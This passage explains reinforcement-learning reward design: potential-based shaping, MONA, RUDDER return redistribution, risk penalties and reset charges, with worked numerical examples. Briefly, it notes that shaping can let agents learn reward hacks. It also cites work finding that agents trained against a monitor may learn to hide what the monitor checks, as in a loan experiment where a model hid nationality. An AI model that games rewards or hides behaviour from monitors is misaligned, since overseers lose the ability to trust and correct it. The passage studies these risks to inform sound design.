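Shaping makes the agent with the cut-off accept, because the value of the receipt appears before the cut-off. The agents that double losses or penalise per-step variance accept the sure 5, since the payment no longer looks like a loss, but they still refuse the coin toss because its result still varies. The discounting agent makes the same choices as before, because the potential uses the same γ and so preserves its short-sighted goal. The guarantee of Ng and colleagues covers only agents that maximise expected return,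 and shaping changes the choices of the agents in the middle three rows.

With an accurate Φ, shaping also closely resembles MONA, but the two respond differently to mistakes in Φ. Suppose Φ is 2 after the payment instead of 5. The payment then scores −1, and the next step scores 8 or −2, an average of 3. A risk-neutral agent that counts both steps still expects a total of 2 and accepts, whereas a MONA agent with the same estimate counts only the −1 and refuses. Because later rewards correct the designer's mistakes, shaping doesn't stop the agent from learning plans that the designer failed to foresee, including reward hacks.

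The condition at the end of an episode is easy to break. If Φ stayed at 5 after the final step, an agent that paid 3 and received nothing would score 2 for the first step and 0 for the second, so it would choose to pay 3 for nothing. A survival bonus breaks the same condition. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to setting Φ to −100 throughout. To keep the goal unchanged, the designer would have to add 100 to the reward for the final step, which would exactly cancel the advantage of surviving longer. If the agent bootstraps at a time limit used only for training, Φ should keep its usual value there, because the task hasn't ended.

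### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Choosing Φ well requires already knowing much of the answer. Return redistribution, as in RUDDER, instead learns the early feedback from complete runs. A network predicts the run's final total after every step, and each step receives the change in that prediction as its reward. If the network predicts a total of 2 once the agent has paid 3, the step in which it paid receives 2 and the next step receives 5 or −5. An accurate potential would give the same rewards.

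Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods in artificial tasks with delayed rewards and improved scores on Atari games. But their proof that redistributing rewards leaves the best policies unchanged applies only to undiscounted totals. The agent with γ = 0.5 values the original gamble at −0.5 and the redistributed one at 2, so redistribution changes its choice. The new choice is better here, but the change shows that redistribution doesn't preserve a discounting agent's goal.

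The predictions also have to be accurate enough to be useful. If the designer corrects any remaining prediction error in the reward at the end of the run, a bad prediction may slow a risk-neutral agent's learning but won't change its goal. It can still mislead an agent that ignores the end of the run. A network trained without examples of a rare disaster can't attribute the disaster to the step that caused it, and redistribution can't include losses that appear only after the run ends.

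### Matching the remedy to the problem

The remedies in the table solve different problems, and a designer who misdiagnoses an agent's caution may choose one that has no effect.

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early costs look like losses | Potential-based shaping or return redistribution | Proofs for risk-neutral agents, tests of learning speed |
| A risk penalty punishes predictable changes in reward | Apply the penalty to the whole return | Tests in simulated tasks |
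| The agent ignores what follows a training time limit | Bootstrap at the limit | Tests on simulated robots |
| Resets hide damage | Charge for resets | Tests on simulated robots, with mixed results |
| The agent's model is inaccurate | Plan with a lower γ | Proofs, tests in small tasks |
| The agent learns plans its overseer can't follow | MONA | Tests in three simple settings |
| Frequent results provoke overreaction | Keep reports separate from scores | Mixed results with investors, only a proposal for AI agents |

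Applying a risk penalty to the whole return lets the agent accept a guaranteed early loss for a later gain, but the agent still ignores rewards that come after the period the return covers. The agent also gets less frequent feedback, which makes learning harder. Reward shaping can restore some of that feedback. Without discounting, the rewards it adds sum to the same total in every run from a given start, so they don't affect how much the return varies.

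A charge for resets works only if it depends on what the agent did. In the earlier example, a delivery robot saves 100 per run by wearing out a motor that costs 150 to replace. If every run ends on schedule after 100 steps, a flat charge of 150 applies however the robot drives, so it continues to wear out its motor. Charging 150 only when the motor is worn out turns the saving of 100 into a loss of 50, so the robot drives carefully. A charge for resets after falls already depends on the robot's behavior, because a robot that avoids falling avoids the charge, but Wan and colleagues still had to tune the amount.

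An overseer can keep reports separate from scores by watching every step but rewarding only the total. The evidence is mixed on whether less frequent reports alone make investors take more risk, and an AI agent that never sees the overseer's reports can't react to them directly. Farquhar and colleagues give another reason for the separation, which is that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to hide what the monitor looks for. Their loan experiment doesn't show that this happened, because the model hid nationality even when they accidentally rewarded mentions of it instead of penalising them.

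The separation fails if the overseer stops the agent whenever a report looks bad. Suppose the overseer sees the payment of 3 and shuts the agent down with probability q before it can collect. The gamble is then worth −3 + 5(1 − q), which is negative when q is above 0.4. A risk-neutral agent that has learned this will refuse the gamble, even though its score does not penalise the loss. An overseer can reduce the problem by setting a limit on temporary losses in advance, and stopping the agent only when a loss exceeds that limit or there is a danger of permanent harm.
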